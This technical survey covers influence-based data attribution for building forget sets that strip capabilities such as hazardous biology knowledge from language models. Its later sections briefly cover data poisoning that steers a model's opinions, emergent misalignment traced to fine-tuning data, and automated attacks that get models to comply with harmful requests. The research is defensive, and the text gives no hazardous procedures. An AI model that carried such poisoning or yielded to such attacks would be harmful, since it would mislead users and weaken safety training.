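The most detailed study of this kind is by Matlin and colleagues, accepted at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2026. They used the taxonomy from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Each of the 576 combinations, such as Health × Academic Writing, is a bin. They then used TrackStar to score a balanced sample of 5.68 million documents from OLMo3-7B's corpus. The taxonomy doesn't suit code, maths collections, arXiv papers or Wikipedia, so the bins don't include these sources, which make up about 13% of the corpus's distinct documents.

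Four multiple-choice benchmarks were chosen to separate the subject of a question from the type of ability it requires. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA: 10,000 questions about everyday social situations | MMLU Social Sciences: 3,077 questions |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge: 1,172 science questions | MMLU STEM: 3,018 questions |

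For each benchmark, the 576 bin means were standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bin with a negative score therefore helps less than the average bin, but it doesn't necessarily harm the ability.

SocialIQA's bin scores correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge). Those three correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.76 to 0.86 according to the paper's text but 0.53 to 0.86 according to two figure captions. Only the wider range fits the paper's summary statistic, which implies an average of about 0.64.

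Among formats, Documentation, which includes technical manuals and source code, scored highest for the three benchmarks other than SocialIQA, at +1.97 to +2.40 averaged over topics. For SocialIQA, Customer Support scored highest, at +1.07.

Matlin and colleagues also subtracted the STEM scores from the social scores. The largest topic gap for reasoning was 0.91, for Literature, which scored higher for SocialIQA, while the largest for knowledge was 0.63, for Software Development, which scored higher for MMLU STEM. They conclude that social and STEM reasoning depend on more clearly separate parts of the corpus than social and STEM knowledge do.

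Much of this contrast comes from one bin, Literature × Customer Support, which scored +16.0 for SocialIQA. It accounts for 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's whole profile. Without it, the three low correlations would rise to between 0.35 and 0.37, so SocialIQA would still stand out, but less sharply. Literature's lead over ARC-Challenge would shrink from 0.91 to about 0.17, and the largest gap for reasoning would be 0.67, for Travel, barely more than the 0.63 for knowledge.

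### Splitting prompts by correctness

An average over all prompts mixes questions that the model can answer with questions that it can't. Matlin and colleagues therefore computed each bin's score separately for the two groups and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta z(K) = z_{\text{correct}}(K) - z_{\text{incorrect}}(K)$$

A large positive difference means that the bin's influence is concentrated on questions the model gets right, as expected if the bin supports the ability. The table shows this difference for Literature × Customer Support, along with the bin's overall scores from the study's web page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

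| Benchmark | Score over all prompts | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | +13.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −7.3 | −2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.8 | −2.2 |

The two positive differences mean different things. For SocialIQA, the bin scored +17.6 on questions the model answered correctly and +4.5 on the rest, so it ranked well above average for both. For ARC-Challenge, it scored −0.8 and −6.8, so it was below average for both, but less so on the questions the model got right.

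Splitting questions by whether the model answers them correctly has two weaknesses. The questions it gets wrong may also be longer or worded differently, and the split can't separate those differences from ability. The groups can also be small, since the base model answers 83% of ARC-Challenge correctly, and at a similar rate the incorrect group would contain only about 200 questions. For a forget set, the split is most useful as a check. If a bin scores just as high on questions the model can't answer as on those it can, its score may have little to do with the skill.

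### The strange top bin

It is odd that customer support pages about literature would be the main support for social reasoning. The whole corpus has only about 34,000 documents in this bin, averaging 245 words. Matlin and colleagues describe them as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs. The bin's score has three plausible explanations.

The bin may be a real source of the model's social reasoning. Readers in a book club discuss why characters act as they do, and SocialIQA has similar questions about ordinary people. The higher score on correctly answered questions fits this explanation. But words about mental states are only slightly more common in the bin (6.2 per 1,000 words) than in the corpus (5.1), and Social Life × Q&A Forum, with 15.6, ranks only ninth. The bin also contains only about 10 million of the corpus's 2.1 trillion classified tokens, so the model could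 hardly have learned most of its social reasoning from it.

The book-club discussions may have been misclassified. Wettig and colleagues define Customer Support as content by an organisation for a general audience, such as a troubleshooting guide, and book-club discussions don't fit this well. Their format classifier agreed with the large model it imitates on 91.8% of pages overall and 80.5% in the worst category, counting only pages on which the large model was confident. Small bins are especially vulnerable to such errors. Literature × Creative Writing has 10.7 million documents, so if one in a thousand were mislabelled as Customer Support, they would make up almost a third of the Literature × Customer Support bin. These documents could still be influential, but the bin's name would be misleading.

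The style of SocialIQA's questions might explain this result. The questions are short and conversational, and so are the documents in this bin, where words such as "you" appear about three times as often as in the corpus. The answer format alone can't explain the result, because all four benchmarks are multiple choice. The same bin ranked first for a test of moral judgements about justice on which the model scored 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A bin that supports an ability shouldn't rank first for a test where the model shows no sign of that ability.

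The last two explanations together seem more likely than the bin being a real source. The bin's uniformity may also contribute, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that similar documents share. Across six other social and moral tests, Literature × Customer Support had a mean score of +4.7, while History × Customer Support, another tiny bin, had −9.3. There is no obvious reason why help pages about history would be so bad for social reasoning.

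A developer who finds a bin like this should read a random sample of its documents, then score the bin against control prompts that match the benchmark's style but need no reasoning. If the score stays high, style is the likely cause. Repeating the analysis on another model and corpus would also help, and Matlin and colleagues list two such replications as in progress.

### Unlearning the top-scored documents

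Matlin and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect real effects by making the base model unlearn 200 documents at a time. They used NGDiff, which worsens the model's predictions on those documents while preserving its predictions on other text. NGDiff scales the gradients for these two objectives to equal length so that neither dominates.

For each benchmark and each of the 24 topics, one forget set contained the documents with the highest influence and the other contained random documents from the same topic. With three seeds, this gave 72 pairs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the highest-influence documents than from unlearning the random ones.

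| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect is clear for SocialIQA, but small compared with the model's original accuracy of 80%. For MMLU STEM, the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. MMLU Social Sciences showed no reliable difference, and for ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more. In a separate set of 25 unlearning runs, ARC-Challenge accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on average, so this kind of unlearning may be too weak to reveal which documents matter for that benchmark.

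This test compares documents within a topic, so it measures whether a document's score adds information beyond its topic. It doesn't validate the bin scores. The random documents matched the top-scored ones in topic but not in format, so part of the SocialIQA effect could come from format. Matlin and colleagues leave unlearning individual bins to future work, so nobody has tested whether the Literature × Customer Support bin matters.

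The experiments on whole topics were discouraging. The highest-scoring bin for both MMLU benchmarks was Industrial × Documentation, but unlearning documents on industrial topics did little damage to either. Another experiment used ToMBench, which tests whether a model can infer what people think and intend. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy on three of its subtasks by 12 points more than a control did, with an interval of 4 to 21 points. This topic mattered most, yet its influence score was only middling, and across all 24 topics the scores had almost no rank correlation with the damage.

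### Finding the kind and finding the documents that matter

An attribution method could pick out the right kind of document without finding which documents of that kind affect the model most. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour et al., 2026) tested this with tabular foundation models, which learn to make predictions from tables of data. The researchers trained a small model on 5,000 tasks generated by a program, so they knew which tasks contained features such as missing values or a shortcut (a misleading pattern that happens to predict the answer).

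Bouadi and colleagues held the kind of task fixed by comparing two retrained models, one without the shortcut tasks that had the highest influence scores and one without an equal number of random shortcut tasks. Removing the top-scored tasks lowered ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for the random ones. The researchers use the term "within-provenance faithfulness" for the scores' ability to identify which tasks of the same kind affect performance more.

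TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over several checkpoints, was the best method for finding shortcut tasks but not for finding the tasks that mattered. Shortcut tasks appeared in its top 5% at 1.81 times their share of the data, compared with 1.60 times for an influence function. But the gap between removing top-scored tasks and removing random ones was larger for the influence function, at 0.030 against 0.023. A forget set full of documents on the right subject can therefore be the weaker choice.

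Averaging by kind made the results only slightly more stable. For the influence function, the rank correlation between repeated estimates rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for kinds. The within-kind test also gave mixed or inconclusive results for other features, and the model and dataset were tiny compared with a language model and its corpus. Still, the test carries over well to language models, especially where a developer has the resources to retrain small ones.

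### When a bin can serve as a forget set

A bin's mean score is the wrong number for deciding whether to remove it. Under the usual assumption that effects add up, the effect of removing a whole bin is proportional to the sum of its scores:

$$\sum_{m\in K}\bar I(m) = |K|\,\bar I(K)$$

The Science & Technology × Academic Writing bin has about 1,300 times as many documents as Literature × Customer Support, so its total effect is larger unless its mean score per document is less than 1/1,300 as large. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their number of tokens, large technical and tutorial bins made the biggest positive contributions to SocialIQA. A developer has to calculate these totals from the raw means, because standardising subtracts the average. The raw scores also need to estimate the effect of removing documents, which TrackStar's length-normalised scores don't do.

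A bin is a reasonable forget set if it holds most of the skill's total influence and little of the influence on abilities the developer wants to keep. The 576 bins are too broad to meet this standard for hazardous biology. Removing just the two bins of academic writing on science and on health would delete 61 million documents and 18% of the classified tokens, most of which have nothing to do with pathogens. Academic writing also scored above average for both MMLU benchmarks and ARC-Challenge, so the model would probably lose much of its ordinary scientific ability.

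Retraining experiments support this concern. Wettig and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of topics. One mixture raised science and technology from 4% of the data to 26% and changed the shares of other topics. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 34.0% to 40.6%, while accuracy on SocialIQA fell from 49.9% to 47.8%. Changing the shares of whole topics affects broad abilities, so it is useful for shaping a model but too imprecise for removing one narrow skill.

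Narrower bins would help. Wettig and colleagues suggest subdividing each of their categories, and a developer could define bins such as laboratory protocols in virology. Within such a bin, the developer can compare the effect of removing top-scored documents with that of removing random ones. If removing the top-scored documents damages the skill much more, a ranking can reduce the number of documents to remove. If there is no difference, either the documents are interchangeable or the scores are unreliable, and removing the whole bin is safer than trusting the ranking.

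## Deciding how far down the ranking to cut

A ranking by capability score runs from the most helpful document to the most harmful one, with no natural cutoff. Removing too few documents may leave the skill intact, while removing too many can damage other abilities and discard many documents whose scores are mostly noise.

### A fixed number of documents

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed number of documents or, better, of tokens, because documents vary in length. This makes sense when something other than the ranking limits the size of the cut, such as a decision to give up at most 1% of the training data. It also makes comparisons between methods fair. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* had every method remove exactly 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples, so no method could do better just by removing more.

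A fixed cutoff doesn't account for how much of the training data contributes to a particular skill. The top ten thousand documents might include most of the data that teaches a rare laboratory technique, but only a negligible part of the data that teaches arithmetic.

### A share of the total influence

A developer can instead select documents from the top of the ranking until they account for, say, 80% of all positive influence. This takes fewer documents if the influence is more concentrated.

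Grosse and colleagues measured this concentration in 2023 by scanning over 5 million sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model and fitting curves to the 500 highest scores for each query. For most queries a power law fitted best, meaning the number of sequences with a score near $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was between 2.1 and 2.6 for three of the queries. Any value below 3 gives the fitted distribution an infinite standard deviation, so a few extreme scores can dominate a total.

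On their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Ruis and colleagues' top 5% held about 20%, a relatively even spread by comparison.

Even the highest scores were small in absolute terms. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. On the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence scoring above 1. The answers contain far more information than any one sequence's score accounts for, so the model must have learned them from many sequences.

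To see what a long tail does to a forget set, suppose that a corpus has 10 million documents and half of them have positive scores. Suppose also that the top fraction $p$ of that half holds a share $p^k$ of the positive influence. Choosing $k$ to match the two ends of the range above gives these set sizes:

| Share of positive influence | Top 1% of corpus holds 52% | Top 1% of corpus holds 12% |
|---|---|---|
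| 50% | 79,000 documents (0.8%) | 1.4 million (14%) |
| 80% | 1.3 million (13%) | 3.3 million (33%) |
| 95% | 3.7 million (37%) | 4.5 million (45%) |

For the concentrated query, raising the share of total influence covered from 50% to 95% makes the set 47 times as large. For the diffuse query, covering even half of the influence requires a seventh of the corpus, which is far too much to delete for one narrow skill.

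Much of the tail may be noise. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is, because they sum only the positive scores, so random positive scores add to the total instead of being cancelled by negative ones.

A share of positive influence is also not a share of the capability. In the earlier toy model, documents A, B and C scored 1, 2 and −3, which add up to zero. Scores add up to zero whenever training reaches a minimum, because the documents' gradients then cancel out. The positive total therefore has no fixed relation to how well the model performs. The rule also doesn't suit length-normalised scores such as TrackStar's.

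### A noise floor

Another option is to stop where the scores become indistinguishable from chance. A developer who has a standard error for each capability score, from separate groups of prompts, can compare the number of documents above a threshold with the number expected from noise alone. Suppose 170,000 of 5 million documents score more than two standard errors above zero. About 114,000 would do so by chance, so roughly two-thirds of the list could be noise. At four standard errors, only about 160 documents would pass by chance.

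That last figure assumes accurate standard errors. If each one is estimated from only ten groups of prompts, about 7,800 documents would pass the higher threshold by chance. With fifty groups, about 500 would.

Resampling prompts covers only one source of noise. Vary and colleagues point out that the scores also depend on the random projection, the tokens that EK-FAC samples and the randomness of the trained model. Resampling the first two takes no retraining, but the third usually matters more.

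Influence estimates can vary greatly with training order and random seed. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two examples of one class. One of those examples had high influence when it came first and much lower influence when it came second. The sets chosen by influence functions, TRAK and TracIn also overlapped little across random seeds.

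Their remedy is to define influence as a statistical test. They compare the distribution of a test loss over many training runs that include a document with its distribution over many runs that don't. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the influence $\mu$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. At $\mu = 3.3$, the loss of one trained model is enough to determine whether the document was in its training data, with a 5% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. Their algorithm estimates $\mu$ from a single run by comparing batches that contain the document with batches that don't. On instruction-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reliably found poisoned examples meant to steer the model's opinions.

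A floor for single documents is too strict for a forget set, though. If 10,000 documents each shift the loss by a thousandth of a standard deviation, no test will detect any one document's effect, but together they shift the loss by ten standard deviations.

Testing blocks of the ranking is better. The developer can rank the documents with half of the prompts, then use the other half to compute the mean score of each successive block of 10,000 documents. The cutoff comes where the block means are no longer clearly above zero. Using the same prompts for both steps would be circular, since the top documents rank high partly because noise raised their scores.

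*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) addresses the same selection problem in linear regression. Among all possible sets of a given size, the most influential one will look impressive even if nothing unusual is going on. The method therefore estimates how large the maximum influence would be by chance and provides a significance threshold for it. No comparable method is available for large language models.

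### Stopping by effect

A developer who wants the capability gone can also choose the cutoff by the predicted effect of removal. If the model's mean loss on four-option questions is 0.90, and guessing gives 1.39, the removed set should be large enough to raise the predicted loss by 0.49. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) applies this idea to classifiers by looking for the smallest set whose removal would flip a prediction. One version of its algorithm recalculates the influence estimates as it goes.

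Since the predictions are rough, the developer should check them by retraining small models with several nested sets removed, such as the top 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, and comparing them with models retrained after removing random sets of the same sizes. A natural cutoff is the point after which removing more of the ranked data lowers performance on the skill no more than removing the same amount of random data.

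If accuracy stops falling as more documents are removed but the model still has the skill, the ranking may have missed useful documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removing the documents ranked highest by the published form of TRAK cut accuracy by 8 to 10 points at all three removal sizes, while the drop with a modified EK-FAC grew from 18 points to 44. TRAK's curve was flat because it hadn't ranked the remaining useful documents high enough for them to be removed. A plateau justifies stopping only if accuracy has already fallen close to that of a model that never had the skill.

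### One averaged list or many separate ones

All these rules apply to a single list of averaged scores, but a developer can also take the top documents for each prompt and combine them. The size of the combined set depends on how much the lists overlap. The top 500 documents for each of WMDP's 868 robust biology questions could total anywhere from 500 to 434,000 distinct documents.

This variation was large in the fact-tracing experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, where the union of the top-500 lists for 50 facts ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 documents, depending on the attribution method. Each document appeared on an average of about five lists in the smallest union and 1.4 in the largest. Removing the full unions would have deleted almost four times as many documents for some methods as for others. The researchers therefore took documents from the facts' lists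 in turn (the round-robin rule) until they reached the fixed number.

Averaging can cancel out opposite scores and let large ones dominate. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) points out that this can happen across a model's layers as well as across prompts. One of its alternatives adds up a document's ranks instead of its scores. Another gives $k$ votes to the first document on each prompt's list, $k-1$ to the next and so on, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each prompt. Both ignore prompts that the model gets wrong.

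Separate lists help retain the unusual documents that some prompts depend on. In Wu and colleagues' data-selection experiments, round-robin did relatively well on a benchmark whose influence ranking was an outlier, even though voting did better overall. Round-robin with a fixed total is therefore the safer choice for a hazardous skill made up of separate facts.

### Why summed scores misjudge a group

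Every rule based on totals assumes that the effects of removing documents add up. Suppose a corpus contains two near-duplicate protocols, and removing either one raises the loss by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.40. The separate effects sum to 0.02, a twentieth of the actual increase, and a cut-off at 0.02 per document would leave both protocols in the training data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where each document's separate effect can be calculated exactly. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, then

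$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy, a measure of how strongly a point pulls the fitted model towards itself. The ratio is always greater than $c$ and has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. For two copies, the fortyfold ratio in the invented case requires a leverage of 0.487, close to the maximum of 0.5. This is an extreme case in which almost nothing else in the data teaches the same thing, but a rare hazardous detail could be like that.

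Re-scoring helps with some interactions. Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive procedure that repeatedly removes the most influential point, refits the model and re-scores the remaining points. The sets it found were more influential than those from a single ranking, both in regression and in a small neural network. But it can still miss duplicates, because each copy scores too low to be removed first.

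Refitting after every document is impossible for a language model. A developer could instead refit in a few large rounds, each taking one training run and one scoring pass. If the first round happens to remove one of the two protocols, the effect of the other rises from 0.01 to 0.39, and the second round should find that protocol.

### A second-order correction

Heo and colleagues add a term for interactions without any retraining. Let $u_m = H^{-1}\nabla L(m)$, so that removing a set $S$ from a corpus of $N$ documents shifts the parameters by about

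$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m\in S} u_m$$

The ordinary influence formula multiplies this shift by the slope of the query loss. Heo and colleagues also include the curvature of the query loss, $H_q$:

$$L_{\setminus S}(q) - L(q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top}\delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^{\top} H_q\,\delta_S$$

Substituting the shift gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m\in S} I(m,q) \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{m\in S}\sum_{m'\in S} u_m^{\top} H_q\, u_{m'}$$

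The first part is the usual sum of scores. The second has a term for every pair of documents. Assuming that $H_q$ has no negative curvature, the term is positive when both documents push the model in directions that affect the query similarly. One pair hardly matters in a large corpus because of the factor $1/N^2$, but 1,000 similar documents contribute a million terms. The formula also works for an averaged query, since the curvature of a mean loss is the mean of the curvatures.

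To test the correction, Heo and colleagues retrained small models on six combinations of dataset and architecture, leaving out groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. The plain sum was close to useless in the harder settings. The correction gave the highest correlation in all six and raised it by up to 0.67.

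The correction doesn't fix the case of the two protocols. For two identical documents with positive scores, the pair's predicted effect can be at most four times that of one document, or 0.04 instead of 0.40. In the toy model, the query loss has no curvature, so the correction is zero and the predicted effect of removing A and B stays at 1, although the true effect is 3. The missing part comes from the training loss. Once some documents are removed, the rest constrain the parameters less, so the parameters shift by more than $\delta_S$.

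*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) had tried to correct the parameter shift itself. The correction worked for linear models, but in deep networks neither the corrected nor the plain estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining. When Heo and colleagues added the same correction term to their own method, it either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

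### When the top of the list does worse than random

Heo and colleagues also used their formula to choose fine-tuning data. From about 270,000 examples, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Selecting the examples with the highest ordinary influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 for the corrected method. On school maths problems, selecting by ordinary influence gave a score of 19, compared with 47 for random selection.

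This result concerns adding data, so it doesn't show that removing the top documents would do less damage than removing random ones. The likely cause of the result is redundancy. In a smaller experiment with images, the top examples in the ordinary ranking came from only a few classes. Redundancy matters less for a forget set, but a developer with a fixed number of removals could still use all of them on one part of a skill and leave the other parts untouched.

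The correction also has opposite effects on documents that resemble those already selected, lowering their priority when adding data and raising it when removing data, as a forget set requires. Heo and colleagues tested the correction on a language model only for adding data.

### Documents with negative scores

Removing a document with a negative score should make the model better at the skill, so these documents normally stay in the training data. Hu and colleagues note that standard selection methods likewise take only positive scores. There are exceptions:

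- A document can have a negative mean and still teach one dangerous detail, if it helps a lot on one prompt and hurts slightly on many others. Separate lists will find it.
- If a close copy of a high-ranking document has a negative score, the sign is more likely to be noise than a real difference, and the two should go together.

The sign of a point's effect can also change during removal. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which two points both have positive effects, yet removing both does less than removing one of them, because once the first is gone, removing the second helps the model. Re-scoring between rounds can detect this, unlike a single ranking.

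### Searching for near-duplicates after ranking

A model may still be able to complete a passage after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They deleted every exact occurrence of these passages and retrained from scratch, and the new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the surviving passages had near-duplicates or shared shorter phrases with other documents, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences. These tests measured memorised text. A skill is probably harder to remove, because documents can teach it without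 sharing any phrases.

The search for copies should come after the ranking because scores don't reliably find them. Noise alone can put two almost identical pages far apart in the ranking. If at least one copy makes the list, a text search can find the rest wherever they rank. MinHash, a common tool for this, compares compact summaries of the short phrases in each document. Paraphrases share few phrases, so searching by similarity of meaning can help find them. If all the copies rank low, as with the two protocols, only a search for the subject itself will find them.

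A developer who removed duplicates before scoring to save computation needs to keep a record of which documents were copies, so that they can remove every copy of a selected document. They also need to measure the expanded set, with the copies included, against the size limit and test that set by retraining. An irrelevant page near the top of the ranking can bring in thousands of others that share its legal notice or page template, so it is worth reading a sample of each large cluster before adding it.

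## Whether the top-ranked documents make a usable forget set

A developer who has cut the ranking and added the near-duplicates has a candidate forget set. It is usable only if a model trained without it loses the capability and little else. Four checks can show this:

- Removing the set hurts the capability more than removing equally many random documents, and more than removing random documents on the same topic. If it does no better than its own topic, a topic filter would have been enough.
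- The loss appears on questions that weren't in the query.
- Other abilities stay about the same.
- The result holds when the developer retrains with another seed, and preferably when another attribution method chooses the documents.

For a hazardous capability, the developer also needs to know how quickly the model relearns it from relevant text. None of the experiments below applies all of these checks to an influence ranking of pretraining documents, but most cover some of them.

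### Adding a document once more

The evidence from the largest model and corpus comes from adding documents, not removing them. In the tail-patch test by Chang and colleagues, one extra training step on a sentence retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average. The increase was 0.52% for sentences annotated as stating the fact, 0.41% for sentences retrieved by BM25, and 0.31% for sentences retrieved by Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning.

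The passages that TrackStar found in C4 help explain the gap. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about as many matched only part of it, such as a name. When the model wrongly classed the word "Présent" as English, one top passage was a website notice that repeated the word "English" many times. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which may support a guess that Shumye was Ethiopian. Other top passages were noise, such as the page for a gaming podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed.

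Removing such passages could lower a model's score by weakening its guesses while leaving its real knowledge in place. This may matter less for stronger models, since TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often when the model had more parameters and more training.

An extra training step on a page also can't show what removing the page would do. If the corpus contains a thousand equivalents, training on the page again may still raise the probability, even though removing it would probably have little effect while the equivalents remain.

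### Removing the documents behind fifty facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* ran its removal test on a 300-million-parameter model fine-tuned on examples made from encyclopedia sentences. The test covered 50 facts that the model had learned from those examples. At the largest removal size, the researchers removed 11,522 examples per attribution method, which is the number of annotated sources for the 50 facts. They retrained with eight new seeds for each selection, except for text search and the annotated sources, where they used three. With nothing removed, the retrained models correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

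| Examples removed | Accuracy lost on the 50 facts (points) | Share of each fact's sources removed | Accuracy lost on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |
| BM25's picks | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Plain gradient product | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| Gradient product with log-odds | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
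| TRAK with log-odds throughout | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC with log-odds | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |

Influence methods don't always beat text search. The plain gradient product and the published form of TRAK did no better than BM25, whose result is uncertain by about five points either way. Dropping one weighting factor from TRAK raised its effect from 8 points to 40. A poor result for one influence method is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a developer has to test the exact version that produced the list.

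The good results convincingly hold across seeds, because the scores came from one training run and the performance drops were measured in eight others. The experiment has no random-removal baseline, but the number of examples removed can't explain a 44-point drop, because they were only 0.7% of the data and removing several other selections of the same size lowered performance by less than 10 points.

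Accuracy fell by 44 points even though most of the annotated sources were still in the data. Some of the highest-ranked examples teach an answer pattern rather than a particular fact. For questions about a person's native language, such examples could teach that the answer is a language, and which languages are common. Without them, the model also did worse on other facts of the same types (the "similar facts" in the table). On 2,590 facts of other types, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points.

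Loss on facts similar to those in the query is collateral damage for someone removing a single fact, but it is partly the goal for someone removing a skill, because those facts are unseen questions that test the skill. Here that loss was only about a third of the loss on the facts in the query, so a developer who tested a forget set only on its own query could overestimate its effect about threefold.

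Losing an answer pattern may also be easy to reverse. If the model still has the knowledge but no longer produces answers of the right kind, a few examples of the format might restore the ability. The experiment didn't test relearning, so it can't show whether the model lost the knowledge or only the pattern.

### Removing tokens for hazardous biology

Quirke and colleagues' biosecurity experiment is the closest to the intended use. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strongly filtered data, so much of the relevant knowledge had to come from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the documents published with WMDP for unlearning and the rest from O'Brien and colleagues' general training data. At the batch size used, fine-tuning takes about 1,000 steps, short enough for MAGIC to follow the whole run.

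Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, against 0.003 for a random 10%.

Random removal is a stricter comparison than it seems, because 85% of the data came from the WMDP documents, and so did most of the randomly removed tokens. The ranking must therefore contain information that the topic alone doesn't provide. Matlin and colleagues also compared documents within a topic in their unlearning test, but found a clear effect on only one of four benchmarks.

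The effect is small, though. A rise of 0.062 in the loss is equivalent to the probability of a correct answer falling from 50% to 47%, so the retrained model may answer nearly as many questions correctly as before. Quirke and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test questions or a test of relearning.

The result comes from fine-tuning LoRA adapters (small added matrices) on a concentrated source of biology knowledge. In pretraining, that knowledge is spread over far more text, and the run is hundreds of times longer. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods like MAGIC for ambitious filtering of biosecurity knowledge because such filtering needs very high accuracy. But in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, MAGIC's scores became unreliable over a full pretraining run, even for a small model.

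Removing tokens is also more precise than removing documents. Removing a forget set of whole documents would delete the neutral text around the influential tokens and could do more damage to other abilities.

### Filtering out unsafe behaviour

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour can often compare influence estimates with a classifier that recognises harmful text. Quirke and colleagues describe a study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who used a GRPO query to trace emergent misalignment to fine-tuning examples. Filtering out those examples reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful data, and sometimes more. But in related work by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, most of the misalignment remained after the removal.

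In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that matters for forget sets. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.01.

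| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of internal representations, 8B model | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, 8B model | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients, 8B model | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| EK-FAC, 1B model | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Sharing the subject and style of the unsafe answers was enough to put many of the safe answers near the top of the attribution rankings. In biology, the equivalent safe documents would be texts on vaccines, treatment and laboratory safety, which a developer would usually want to keep.

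This test checks whether a method finds examples with the right label, not whether it finds those with the largest effect. Jiao and colleagues also retrained without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the model became safer. Still, a classifier is simpler and more reliable if it can recognise the unwanted material from its text.

Influence estimates are more useful when relevant documents are hard to identify from their wording. For a fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words no longer identified the source. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the top 50 results from gradient similarity contained 63% of the relevant documents, compared with 31% for BM25.

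*Follow the Gradient* (October 2026) studies how fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safety training even if no example looks harmful. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the top 20%, trained three models on the rest, and measured how often an automated attack got each model to comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they also had a language model judge the safety of every example and removed the 20% it rated least safe.

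| Model | Full dataset | Judge's filter | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

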